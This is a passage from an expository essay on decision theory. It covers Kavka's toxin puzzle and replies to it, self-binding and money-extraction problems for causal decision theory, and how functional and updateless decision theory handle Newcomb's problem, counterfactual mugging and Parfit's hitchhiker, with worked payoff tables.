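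If Mele is right, an intention need not be based on a reason for the act, but the agent must not be convinced that she won't even try. Most people fail this test because they know they will have no reason to drink and so are sure they won't. Mele therefore agrees that ordinary people cannot win, but he explains this differently. On his account, the woman's difficulty comes from what she expects herself to do, and she might expect something else if she thought drinking would be rational.

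### A calculation she cannot use

*Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner, 2024) replaces the perfect scanner with a lie detector that makes mistakes. The agent chooses whether to intend to drink and whether to tell the truth about it. Let *M* be the value of the prize, *T* the cost of the illness, *t* the chance that the detector recognises a true statement, and *l* the chance that it catches a lie. In Wapner's example, *M* is 1,000,000, *T* is 100,000, *t* is 0.9 and *l* is 0.8.

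| | She tells the truth | She lies |
|---|---|---|
| She intends to drink | *tM* − *T* = 800,000 | *lM* − *T* = 700,000 |
| She does not intend to drink | (1 − *t*)*M* = 100,000 | (1 − *l*)*M* = 200,000 |

The best option is to intend to drink and say so. If the detector is equally accurate about truths and lies, this is better than not intending to drink whenever its accuracy exceeds 1/2 + *T*/(2*M*), which is only 55% with these figures. Wapner estimates that current lie detection is roughly 70% to 80% accurate, so someone could run the experiment, although he knows of no one who has.

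Wapner nevertheless says the model fails, because a rational agent who knows she will not drink the toxin cannot choose anything in the top row. The best she can do is lie, with a 20% chance that the detector misses it. Someone who wrongly believed that drinking could affect the earlier payment would probably do much better.

The model also doesn't show whether she should drink. It subtracts 100,000 for the illness from the payoff of everyone who intends to drink, as though nobody could later drop the intention. In effect, it compares a policy of intending and drinking with a policy of doing neither. If she formed the intention and then poured the toxin away, the first entry would rise from 800,000 to 900,000.

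Wapner compares the puzzle to a golf swing. The follow-through cannot affect the ball, which has already left the club, but a golfer who knew that he could not follow through would be unable to swing properly. The comparison shows how a later movement can matter to an earlier one without causing it. Unlike the golfer, however, the woman has all morning to reconsider, and she will be ill if she drinks the toxin.

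### Gauthier's couch

Gauthier rejects the second step of Kavka's argument. In his version, a shrewd judge of intentions pays a woman at midnight if she intends to drink the toxin at eight the next morning. If she forms that intention and then drinks, she ends up a million dollars richer and ill for a day, which is better than never forming it. Her commitment therefore passes the test Gauthier applies to the farmer's assurance, and he says she should drink. In his view, her reasons for drinking come from her reasons for forming the intention, rather than the other way round.

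Gauthier knows this sounds mad, so he offers a comparison. Suppose that just before midnight she could have herself tied to a couch with a tube in her mouth. At eight, a timed lock would release the toxin into the tube, and a second lock would free her later. If the donor accepted this as evidence of her intention, and she had no more comfortable way to convince him, she would surely do it. She would suffer a miserable night as well as a day's illness, but a million dollars is worth both. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational for her to make up her mind to drink, since she would get the same money and avoid the bad night.

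We can put figures on this by keeping Wapner's 100,000 for the illness and adding 20,000 for the night on the couch.

| | Value of the whole plan before midnight | Value of what remains at eight, once she has the money |
|---|---|---|
| Use the couch | 880,000 | −100,000, with no choice left |
| Make up her mind and drink | 900,000 | −100,000 |
| Make up her mind, then refuse | Not a plan she can form | 0 |
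| Form no intention | 0 | Does not arise |

The couch is worth 880,000 more than doing nothing, and making up her mind would be worth another 20,000 if it worked. But these figures compare ways of getting the money. The question at eight is whether to drink or refuse, a choice that a woman tied to the couch, like the leader in MacIntosh's exoskeleton, no longer has. The argument therefore shows that being bound to drink is worthwhile, but not that an unbound woman should drink.

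Gauthier's critics have to explain why she needs the couch. She has the same aims and the same information either way, and only her own view of rationality seems to prevent her from forming the intention without it. Gauthier complains that such a view leaves her having to outwit her own rationality. The critic can answer that only someone who will drink when nothing makes her can form the intention that way, and that this is the act in dispute. Seeing that it would be useful to be such a person does not give her a reason to drink.

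The donor might not accept the couch anyway. Gauthier admits that the donor could see it as a way to avoid having any intention at all. A woman who lies waiting for the tube to open expects to swallow the toxin, but she could expect that without intending it.

### Whether a good plan makes each step rational

Levy agrees with Gauthier that it is rational to intend to drink. But he rejects a principle he finds in Gauthier's work, that if it is rational to intend an act in certain expected circumstances, it is rational to perform it when those circumstances arise. The intention is rational because it wins the money, but drinking does not win anything.

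Levy argues that a promise made only to get rich creates no moral obligation to one's past self, so she doesn't owe it to herself to drink, even if her intention was a promise to herself. At most, the promise gives her a practical reason to drink, based on her own interests, but refusing serves those interests better because she keeps the million either way.

Levy also considers the course in which she sincerely intends to drink, receives the money and then changes her mind, which leaves her with the million and no illness. Gauthier answers that nobody can choose this course as a whole, because someone who plans to change her mind can't sincerely intend to drink. That is a good answer to someone making plans the evening before, but it doesn't help a woman who sincerely intended to drink, now has the money, and is wondering for the first time whether to go through with it.

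Levy's main objection is that Gauthier uses different standards for plans and acts. Gauthier calls the plan to intend and drink rational because its outcome is better than the alternative plan's. Levy argues that by the same standard, drinking is rational only if its outcome is better than that of refusing, and it is worse. Gauthier can reply that he applies his standard to ways of deliberating, and that acts are rational if a good way of deliberating recommends them. Levy is right that this needs an argument, because a plan can be worth adopting as a whole even if one of its steps is irrational. He has not shown that Gauthier's view is incoherent, but he does show that the plan's benefits don't settle whether drinking is rational.

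Drinking the toxin could also do much more harm than a day's illness. Suppose it were as bad for her as losing $999,000. She would still be $1,000 better off than if she had never formed the intention, so by Gauthier's test she should drink, even though she could refuse and keep the million without suffering the harm. Parfit makes the same objection about the threat-ignorer, whose disposition once saved his life.

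Mele returned to the puzzle in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996), largely to criticise how Gauthier and Edward McClennen connect rationally forming an intention with rationally acting on it. His earlier example of Ted already separates the two. It is rational for Ted to intend, at midnight, to drink the toxin, because the intention earns him a million dollars. The next day, he still has no reason to drink it, so Mele does not think the intention has made drinking rational. Mele does not call drinking irrational either, since Ted cannot avoid it and there is no point in his trying. Gauthier could limit his principle to acts the agent can avoid, and then Ted would not be a counterexample.

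Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on planning, wants to explain why people should keep many of their resolutions, but without concluding that the woman should drink the toxin. In *Bratman on Intending*, Alberts describes two views that Bratman finds inadequate, sophistication and resolution. Under sophistication, an agent does whatever she ranks highest when the time comes, so this view cannot explain why she should keep a resolution when she is tempted. Under resolution, she may have to stick to a plan even when she has good reason to rank her options differently.

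In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman instead proposes a no-regret condition. Roughly, an agent should keep to a plan, even if she now prefers to drop it, when she will later be glad she kept to it and would regret having given it up. A woman who has resolved not to smoke tonight may come to want a cigarette more than she wants to keep her resolution. She will be glad tomorrow if she holds out, so the condition supports holding out. It does not support drinking the toxin. An agent who drinks it will be ill that night and wish she had poured it away, whereas she would not regret pouring it away. She should therefore drop the plan, and because she can foresee this, she cannot rationally form the intention to drink.

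This condition explains why resisting temptation seems sensible and drinking the toxin does not. But if we set moral obligation aside, the condition also implies that the farmer should not return her neighbour's help, since she will be happier in Florida if she has not spent a week on his harvest. Gauthier could also ask why the woman should regret anything when she is ill but rich. She can be glad that she formed the intention and still regret drinking, so Bratman needs her to consider only whether she was right to carry out the plan.

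*Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) offers a counterexample to Bratman's account and revises the condition. The revised condition still has a later self look back, but it concerns self-trust, meaning whether she will still think she was right to rely on her earlier intention. The woman would probably fail this test too, because as she lay in bed with cramps she could hardly say that the intention had been a good guide to what to do that afternoon.

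### What she can do instead

The million gives her a reason to cause herself to have the intention, which Bratman, as Levy reports, distinguishes from a reason to intend. It would lead her to look for a hypnotist, a penalty clause or a couch, and a causal decision theorist would tell her to use any of these that the billionaire permitted. Under Kavka's rules she has no such device, so she will probably not get the money.

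Otherwise she needs a different view of what it is rational to do tomorrow. She might accept Gauthier's view, or McClennen's theory of resolute choice, on which an agent can have reason to carry out a plan because she adopted it. On a policy-selection theory, she should also drink if drinking is part of the best policy. Someone who already held such a view could expect to drink and so could intend to. But she cannot talk herself into one of these views tonight just to get the money, and any other way of making herself believe one would presumably be another gimmick the contract forbids.

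## What causal decision theory advises an agent who can bind herself

Causal decision theory tells an agent who can bind herself to do so whenever being bound has good enough effects. Kavka's billionaire removes this option by banning every device that would commit the woman to drinking. But suppose an agent hears about Newcomb's problem before the predictor examines her, and nothing stops her from binding herself. Binding herself to take only one box raises her expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so it is worth up to $979,000 to her.

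In this calculation, her later behaviour is one more thing in the world she can influence today. The advice becomes more awkward for the causal theorist when the agent pays to protect herself from her own future use of the theory.

### A seller who profits from causal reasoning

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a sale in which a causal agent loses money she could have kept by doing nothing. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, he predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy. They both believe his prediction is 75% likely to be right. She cares only about money and has no coin or other random device that he cannot predict.

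Whichever box she buys has a 25% chance of holding $3, so her expected return is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. If she buys nothing, she loses nothing.

The causal rule gives a different answer because it uses the probability she assigns to a box being full before she treats her own choice as evidence. Let *p*₀ be her probability that the seller expected her to buy nothing, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ her probabilities that he expected her to buy the first box and the second. The first box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These sum to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Under the causal rule, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50, which is better than buying nothing.

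Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that her box is probably empty. She also thinks the other box is at least 75% likely to be full, so she wishes she had bought that one.

Now suppose the sale is on Tuesday and the seller made his prediction on Sunday. On Monday, he offers to call off the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday, although she may not know which, and she expects to lose $0.25 on it. She therefore pays the $0.20, even though she could have kept all her money by refusing both offers.

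| When she considers the purchase | Chance that the box is full | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, predicting what she will do | 25% | −$0.25 |
| Tuesday, choosing a box | At least 50% for one of them | At least +$0.50 |
| Tuesday, after paying | 25% | −$0.25 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone who used another theory on Monday would also pay if she expected to follow the causal rule on Tuesday, so paying on Monday is not the agent's mistake, if she makes one.

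Causal theorists usually explain a change of advice over time by pointing to an intervening event. In Newcomb's problem, for example, binding can influence the prediction only until the predictor makes it. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that this explanation doesn't apply here, because the seller made his prediction before either of her choices.

Schwarz's blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a similar puzzle from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. It suggests another explanation, which is that the agent controls different things at different times. On Monday, she should treat Tuesday's purchase like another person's act. Two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma may regret that they did not both cooperate, but neither could have made that happen alone. This is a good defence of paying the fee, but it does not help with the original sale, in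 which she makes only one choice and still expects to lose by it.

Being able to bind herself on Monday might not help her either. If she could fix then what she will do on Tuesday, her choice still could not influence Sunday's prediction, so under the causal rule one of the boxes would again seem to be worth at least $0.50. She would bind herself to buy it, and if the seller is as accurate about bound buyers as about others, he would still gain $0.25 on average. She needs to bind herself before Sunday. She would then see that binding herself to buy a box would make him likely to leave that box empty, so she would bind herself to buy nothing.

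The seller could still profit with less accurate predictions, which matters because a causal theorist might deny that anyone can predict her this well. If he were right only 55% of the time, he could put $2.10 in each box he expected her not to buy. The causal rule would still value one of the boxes at $0.05 or more, and he would make an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055 on each sale. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people by 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) leaves open whether the sale could ever take place.

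Tossing a coin that the seller could not predict would give her an even chance of a full box and an expected gain of $0.50. But under the causal rule, tossing a coin is never strictly better than buying whichever box she rates higher. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if he saw one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a repair that keeps the causal verdict in Newcomb's problem. The buyer could consider several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second box is. If she judged each purchase by the distribution least favourable to it, she would buy neither box. This would change the theory substantially, since the standard causal rule uses a single distribution.

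### Eve and the apple

The causal agent can also do badly when there is no predictor. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses several puzzles in which an agent makes infinitely many choices that each seem sensible, and ends up ruined. In one, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time.

Meacham gives a version with numbers. The first piece is half the apple, the second is a quarter, and so on. Satan makes each offer in half the time of the one before, so he finishes within two minutes. Eve values each piece at the fraction of the apple it contains, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden, a loss of 10. She knows that taking or refusing one piece will not influence her choices about the others.

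When Satan offers her the first piece, she can reason as follows. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave anyway, so she may as well have this piece too. If she takes only finitely many, one more will do no harm. Either way, she does better by taking it. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and almost 1 if she had stopped after the first hundred.

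Arntzenius and colleagues accept that a rational Eve must take each piece if her choices do not influence one another. She could plan to take a million pieces and then stop, but if she is free to drop the plan, the next piece will be worth taking when Satan offers it. To make this more plausible, they imagine replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. The adviser for piece 37 cannot influence the others, so he serves Eve best by telling her to take it. All the advisers reason well, but Eve ends up taking every piece and loses her place in the Garden.

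Eve would be safe if she could irrevocably bind herself to stop after a million pieces, but the binding would have to be extremely reliable. If it had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of failing at each later offer, she would be virtually certain to take infinitely many pieces.

Unlike Odysseus, Eve wants the same things throughout. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational people should welcome the ability to bind themselves, and that those who lack it may suffer "for their inability to self bind" rather than for being irrational.

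Schwarz reads them as concluding that ideally rational agents need a capacity for binding, and he has some sympathy with that. Their own claim is weaker, that lacking the capacity is no defect of rationality. On their view, a perfectly rational Eve might be unable to bind herself and would then have to leave the Garden. This is harder to accept for anyone who expects perfect rationality to protect people from disasters they can foresee. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* adds that a series of trades, called a money pump, can drain the money of agents in such cases, although nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences.

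### The Binding Principle

Meacham finds a general principle in this defence of causal theory. According to his Binding Principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Being able to bind oneself here means having an extra act available, not extra willpower.

This principle would excuse causal theory both for what happens to Eve and for its advice to a man in the desert. The man knows that Death has predicted whether he will go to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting for him in the predicted city. He is an hour from each city, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside at nightfall, in five hours. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns back towards Damascus until he becomes more confident that Death is there instead. He wastes four hours this way, tired and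 thirsty, before the threat of jackals forces him to settle on the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city at the start and walk straight to it.

A causal theorist choosing a rule for Eve to follow would prefer one that made her stop after a hundred pieces. But if Eve can bind herself, she can do just as well by following causal theory, so cases like hers don't show that causal theory recommends some other theory.

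The Binding Principle does not answer every objection to causal decision theory. If Newcomb's predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, the agent cannot influence it by binding herself, so she will take both boxes and probably get only $1,000. Meacham contrasts this with the version in which both boxes are transparent, which is a problem for evidential decision theory. An evidential agent who could bind herself before seeing the contents would do so, and would probably get the million. The principle therefore removes an objection to evidential theory but leaves the corresponding objection to causal theory. It also does not excuse the purchase from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, because binding does not help the buyer once the seller has made his prediction.

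Meacham rejects the principle by comparing it with a similar one about randomising. The man in the desert would have an even chance of survival if he could choose his city by tossing a coin that Death could not predict. The similar principle would therefore excuse a theory's bad advice to people without such a coin. Meacham replies that a man with a coin faces a different problem, and good advice to him does not excuse bad advice to a man without one. Omniscience would also be useful, but nobody excuses a theory's bad results because they arise only for people who are not omniscient. Similarly, saying that Eve would be fine in some other situation does not answer the objection that causal theory leads her to disaster.

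A causal theorist could make the more modest claim that a theory is not at fault for a disaster that no theory could avoid without binding. Meacham accepts this claim but denies that it helps. He constructs a rule, cohesive decision theory, under which an agent should do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, given her initial beliefs and values. Under this rule, Eve may stop after a hundred pieces even though nothing binds her to stop.

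Cohesive decision theory also has odd results, as Meacham admits. Under it, an alcoholic should go to a bar because her best plan is to go and not drink, even though she expects to drink if she goes. He also allows that causal theory might still be the best theory overall. But his argument shows that Eve's expulsion counts against causal theory, and pointing out how useful binding would be does not answer that objection.

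The comparison with randomising will not persuade everyone. Schwarz has argued that ideally rational agents need a capacity to randomise, so he can accept a similar claim about binding. These claims may be right about ideal agents, but they do not settle what a person with neither capacity should do.

### Whether the later self decides

Schwarz argues that a bound agent no longer decides anything, so her later behaviour cannot show that taking one box is a rational choice. On his view, a rational agent might end up taking one box, but she could not rationally decide to take it.

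McClennen's theory of resolute choice gives the later self a larger role than binding does, since a bound agent has no choice to make. After reaching the limit she set, a resolute Eve can still take the next piece. She understands that one more would be harmless, but refuses it because she has decided to stop.

To accept this, McClennen has to give up a principle he calls separability. Roughly, this is the principle that what an agent should do at any point depends only on what can still happen from there, not on earlier choices or on situations she might have faced but did not. Causal theorists see no reason for Eve to give it up, because the plan was useful for stopping her from taking infinitely many pieces, and refusing this one piece does nothing to stop her from taking the others.

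At the opposite extreme, Hedden (2012) argues in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that requirements of rationality apply only to what he calls time-slices, meaning the agent as she is at a moment. On his view, her options are the decisions she can make at that moment. He argues that an option must be something she can do and believes she can do, and that her options must depend only on her beliefs and desires. Carrying out a plan over several days does not meet these conditions, because her present state of mind does not settle whether she will follow through.

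On this view, only individual decisions can be irrational, not sequences of acts. If the buyer had good reasons to pay the fee on Monday and would have had good reasons to buy a box on Tuesday, ending up poorer over the two days does not show that she was irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues agree that if each of an agent's choices is rational, decision theory gives no further grounds for criticising her.

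Hedden's view still allows binding. Odysseus can decide now to have his crew tie him up, and the effects of being tied up count in favour of that decision. The view also handles the alcoholic well. She can decide to go to the bar, but going and staying sober all evening is not one of her options, and she should take into account that she will probably drink if she goes.

It is less clear that Hedden's view rules out resolute choice. His main reason for the view is that what a person ought to do should depend on her present mental state. If Eve remembers her plan and still intends to stop, that intention is also part of her present mental state. A defender of McClennen could therefore accept much of Hedden's argument and say that a present intention is a reason to act, but would then have to explain why Eve's intention should outweigh her present desire for more apple.

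### What a causal agent would turn herself into

A causal agent might change how she makes decisions in general, instead of binding herself one case at a time. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) suggests that if she could overwrite her own source code, she would do so to avoid following causal theory in cases like Newcomb's problem. However, the change she would choose is more limited than this implies.

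Suppose a predictor scanned the agent on Monday and then either put a million in an opaque box or left it empty. Another predictor will scan her on Wednesday and then do the same with a second opaque box. Each predictor is 99% accurate and will offer her Newcomb's problem on Thursday, with the usual payoffs. On Tuesday, she can rebuild herself to settle how she will respond to each offer. Let *q* be her probability on Tuesday that the first box contains the million. The causal rule uses the same *q* for every design she could choose, since nothing she does on Tuesday can change what is in that box.

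| What she will take | From Monday's predictor | From Wednesday's predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box from each | 1,000,000*q* | 990,000 | 1,000,000*q* + 990,000 |
| Both boxes from each | 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 | 11,000 | 1,000,000*q* + 12,000 |
| One from Monday's, both from Wednesday's | 1,000,000*q* | 11,000 | 1,000,000*q* + 11,000 |
| Both from Monday's, one from Wednesday's | 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000*q* + 991,000 |

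The last design is $1,000 better than the next best, so she becomes someone who will take only one box from Wednesday's predictor but will still take both from Monday's. She would leave out the exception for Monday's predictor only if including it cost more than the $1,000 it gains her.

Monday's predictor probably foresaw this and left the box empty. The rebuilt agent can therefore expect $11,000 from Monday's predictor and $990,000 from Wednesday's, a total of $1,001,000. Someone who had always been a policy selector would take one box from each and could expect $1,980,000. The causal agent can see this on Tuesday, but she was not a policy selector when the scan took place, and she can no longer change that.

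*Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a causal agent that writes the code for a successor. The successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor, but not if it examined the parent agent. According to the entry, the moment of the successor's creation has an almost magical significance for the successor.

The date of the rebuilding matters only because it determines which predictions the rebuilding can influence. If Wednesday's predictor worked from a copy of Monday's scan, rebuilding on Tuesday would not influence that prediction, and the new agent would take both boxes from Wednesday's predictor too. If the causal agent could have rebuilt herself on Sunday, she would have made herself take one box from each predictor. The design she chooses also depends on her beliefs when she chooses it, whereas an updateless agent ranks policies by the beliefs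 she had before she observed anything.

A causal agent who can bind herself therefore does not end up following a full policy-selection theory. She keeps every exception to it that still looks beneficial when she gets the chance to change. According to causal theory, this is what she should do, but it seems arbitrary that her later conduct should depend on when she gained access to her own source code.

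A causal theorist could try to get the benefits of binding without rebuilding the agent, by having her follow whatever policy she would have committed to earlier. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this policy-CDT. An agent who follows it would refuse to pay the seller's fee on Monday, since buying nothing on Tuesday costs less than opting out, but she would still buy a box in the original sale, where there is no earlier choice.

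It is also unclear how far back policy-CDT should start. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If policy-CDT starts from her first decision, it recommends taking one box, because on Thursday she would have wanted to commit herself to that. If she had no decision to make about the peppermint, her first decision would come after the prediction, and policy-CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Few causal theorists will want their verdict on Newcomb's problem to depend on whether the agent had an unrelated decision to make earlier. A policy-selection theorist avoids this by always starting from the same early point of view, but must then justify having the agent act on beliefs she no longer holds.

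### Binding oneself before knowing the problem

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent hears about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. She could still have bound herself in advance to take one box in any problem of this kind. Schwarz notes that whether this would have been wise depends on which problems she was likely to face, since a different predictor might reward people who would take both boxes.

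Wolfgang Spohn, who had argued for taking both boxes since 1976, came to think that causal theory itself supports taking one. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that people misdescribe Newcomb's problem because they do not distinguish an act from the decision that causes it. On his view, if a woman in the toxin puzzle firmly decides before midnight to drink the toxin, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and her drinking the next day. She should decide to drink because the decision, rather than the drinking, causes the reward.

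Spohn applies this to Newcomb's problem. If the agent decides to take one box before the predictor examines her, her decision causes both the prediction and the act. She should make that decision because it brings her the million, and when she reaches the boxes she simply carries it out.

He insists that this is still causal theory, because he does not count every correlation between an act and an outcome as a reason. He considers a gene that causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke. If smoking were harmless, a person with the desire would have no reason to resist it, because resisting would not remove the gene. But if the desire itself caused cancer, a rational person would avoid having the desire and so would not smoke.

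Spohn's argument depends on when the decision takes place. For Spohn, someone in the toxin puzzle who has decided refuses to reconsider and does not even think that she might. This makes deciding very similar to binding oneself. Spohn can say that Kavka's woman has not really decided if she expects to reconsider, but she would then need to know how to make the kind of decision he describes.

Spohn's account faces a further difficulty in Newcomb's problem, where the agent seems to make up her mind only after she has heard the offer. He replies that she may have been committed to taking one box all along and discover this by deliberating. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and he thinks they can have unnoticed commitments too. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

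An agent who discovers such a commitment can be glad of it, because it has probably made her rich. But discovering how one will act is different from deciding how to act, and Spohn's own analysis favours taking both boxes if the agent decides only after the prediction. So an agent who stands in front of the boxes and finds that she has not already decided should still take both.

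## How functional and updateless decision theory choose policies

Even on Spohn's version of causal theory, an agent who made no decision before the prediction should take both of Newcomb's boxes. On functional decision theory she should take only one, even if she first hears of the problem when the boxes are in front of her. Yudkowsky and Soares reach this verdict by changing what she imagines when she compares her options, rather than by holding her to an earlier plan, since she has none.

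When a causal agent imagines taking one box, she holds the prediction constant. A functional agent thinks of her choice as the answer that a fixed procedure gives for her beliefs, aims and observations, and she asks what would happen if this procedure gave a different answer. The predictor had to work out the same answer before filling the box, so if she imagines a different answer, she also imagines different contents.

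### Subjunctive dependence

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world both add 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other will show it too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. So a prediction subjunctively depends on an agent's decision procedure if the prediction would have been different had the procedure given a different output.

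Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies the number on a calculator would have written a different number if the calculator had shown one. Correlation alone is not enough. The scribe's calculator and one in Tokyo might both happen to be pink, but the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

A prediction can depend on an agent's decision procedure even if the predictor doesn't run a copy of the agent. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper on functional theory, Death may consult an appointment book that reliably lists where each person will be. For the book to be reliable, its entries must depend on people's decision procedures, however the entries were made. A correlation alone is not enough. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both of Newcomb's boxes, and the predictor uses only eye colour.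 A blue-eyed functional agent who knows this will take both boxes, because her eyes would be blue whatever her procedure's output.

### The functional rule

Yudkowsky and Soares write the causal and functional rules in the same notation. The agent has probabilities *P* and a graph *G* whose arrows show what depends on what. The operator *do*, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it and leaves the rest alone. *V* is the utility she ends up with, and *x* is what she has observed. The two rules are

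$$\text{CDT}(P,G,x) = \arg\max_a E\big(V \mid do(\text{ACT}=a),\ \text{OBS}=x\big)$$

$$\text{FDT}(P,G,x) = \arg\max_a E\big(V \mid do(\text{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\big)$$

where "arg max" picks the *a* that makes the expression after it largest. On the right of the second formula, FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of her own procedure. She does not need to know its value to reason about it, so the rule is not circular.

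A causal agent considers the effects of changing her act, while a functional agent considers what would follow from changing the output of her decision procedure, which would change both her act and any prediction of it. After observing *x*, a causal agent stops considering possibilities in which *x* is false. A functional agent instead uses *x* to identify the output she is choosing, the one her procedure gives for *x*, and her calculation still includes the possibility that she never observes *x*.

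### The updateless rule

Wei Dai set out the first version of updateless decision theory in a 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He treats the agent as a program that takes all her memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program in various places. Her choice of output for a given input determines what happens wherever her program, or a logically equivalent one, receives that input.

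McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact statement of Dai's improved version. The agent considers every map *f* from the inputs she might receive to the outputs she might return, and she rates each map by

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where *E* runs over the complete histories the world might have, *U(E)* is the utility of a history, and *M(f, E)* is the probability of that history if her procedure implements *f*. She finds the best map, *f\**, without using any input. When she then receives an input *x*, she returns *f\**(*x*).

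In Dai's original version, the agent chose an output for each input separately, which can go wrong. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms. One sees the number 1 and the other sees the number 2. Each writes down A or B, and both win a prize if the letters differ. An agent who sees 1 and considers only that input can't tell which letter to write unless she knows what she would write on seeing 2, and her copy has the same problem. An agent who chooses a whole policy, with an output for every input, can pick "A for 1, B for 2" and win. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of their theory that chooses whole policies, but they present the simpler version because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

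The theory is called "updateless" because the agent does not update on what she learns when she evaluates policies. One of Dai's examples is counterfactual mugging, a problem that *Timeline of decision theory* credits to Vladimir Nesov. An agent has $100. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and asks her for the $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying leaves her with an average of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves her with $100. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses her $100, but an updateless agent still pays because the best policy includes paying. Causal and evidential agents refuse, although, according to the reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay before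 the toss.

An updateless agent still responds to evidence in ordinary cases. Dai describes an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states her probability that the next ball will be red. The policy that scores best has her say 1/2 for the first ball and 4/9 after one red ball, the same answers she would give by updating in the usual way. She departs from ordinary updating only when her act in one situation affects how she fares in others.

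Under the formula above, a functional agent also pays in counterfactual mugging if *P* represents her beliefs before the toss. The theories differ more in how they represent dependence. Functional theory requires a graph of what depends on the agent's procedure. Dai instead gives his agent a "mathematical intuition", the *M* in McAllister's formula, which somehow supplies the probabilities.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

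Yudkowsky and Soares turn Parfit's story of the man stranded in the desert into a decision problem with numbers. In their version, a driver will take a dying woman to town only if she will pay $1,000 once they arrive. The driver cannot enforce payment but can tell with 99% accuracy whether a passenger will pay. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to the woman, and being left to die is worth $0.

| Policy in town | Chance of a ride | Value if she gets one | Expected value |
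|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% | 999,000 | 989,010 |
| Refuse | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Once she is in town, paying leaves her with 999,000 and refusing leaves her with 1,000,000, so a causal agent refuses. The driver can usually foresee this, so she will probably die in the desert unless she can bind herself to pay.

An agent who follows functional decision theory knows, once in town, that she is safe. But when she considers refusing to pay, she imagines her decision procedure outputting "refuse" for a passenger who has reached town. The driver would probably have foreseen that and left her behind. The expected value is 989,010 for paying and 10,000 for refusing, so she pays.

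With these figures, paying is the better policy even if the driver predicts only slightly better than chance, with an accuracy above about 50.03%. If the driver is 99% accurate, the functional agent should pay any fare up to about $989,900. She should hand over $900,000, even though the driver can no longer do anything for her, because the policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000 and the policy of refusing is worth only $10,000.

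Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the functional agent thinks she can change the past. She agrees with the causal agent about where she is and what causes what. A reader of the blog post *Desirable dispositions and rational actions* describes Yudkowsky's theory as roughly causal theory with a different account of what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. When the causal agent imagines refusing, she holds the driver's prediction fixed, whereas the functional agent keeps the link between her procedure and the prediction and so has to imagine a different past.

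Both ways of imagining can involve something impossible. If the driver never makes mistakes, the causal agent who imagines refusing to pay in town is imagining that the driver made one. The functional agent stands at a cash machine and imagines that she is still lying in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this but argue that the functional agent's way of imagining is more useful. The causal agent has a better case when the driver is only 99% accurate, because one in a hundred people who would refuse gets a ride anyway and really is in town with $1,000 that she can keep.

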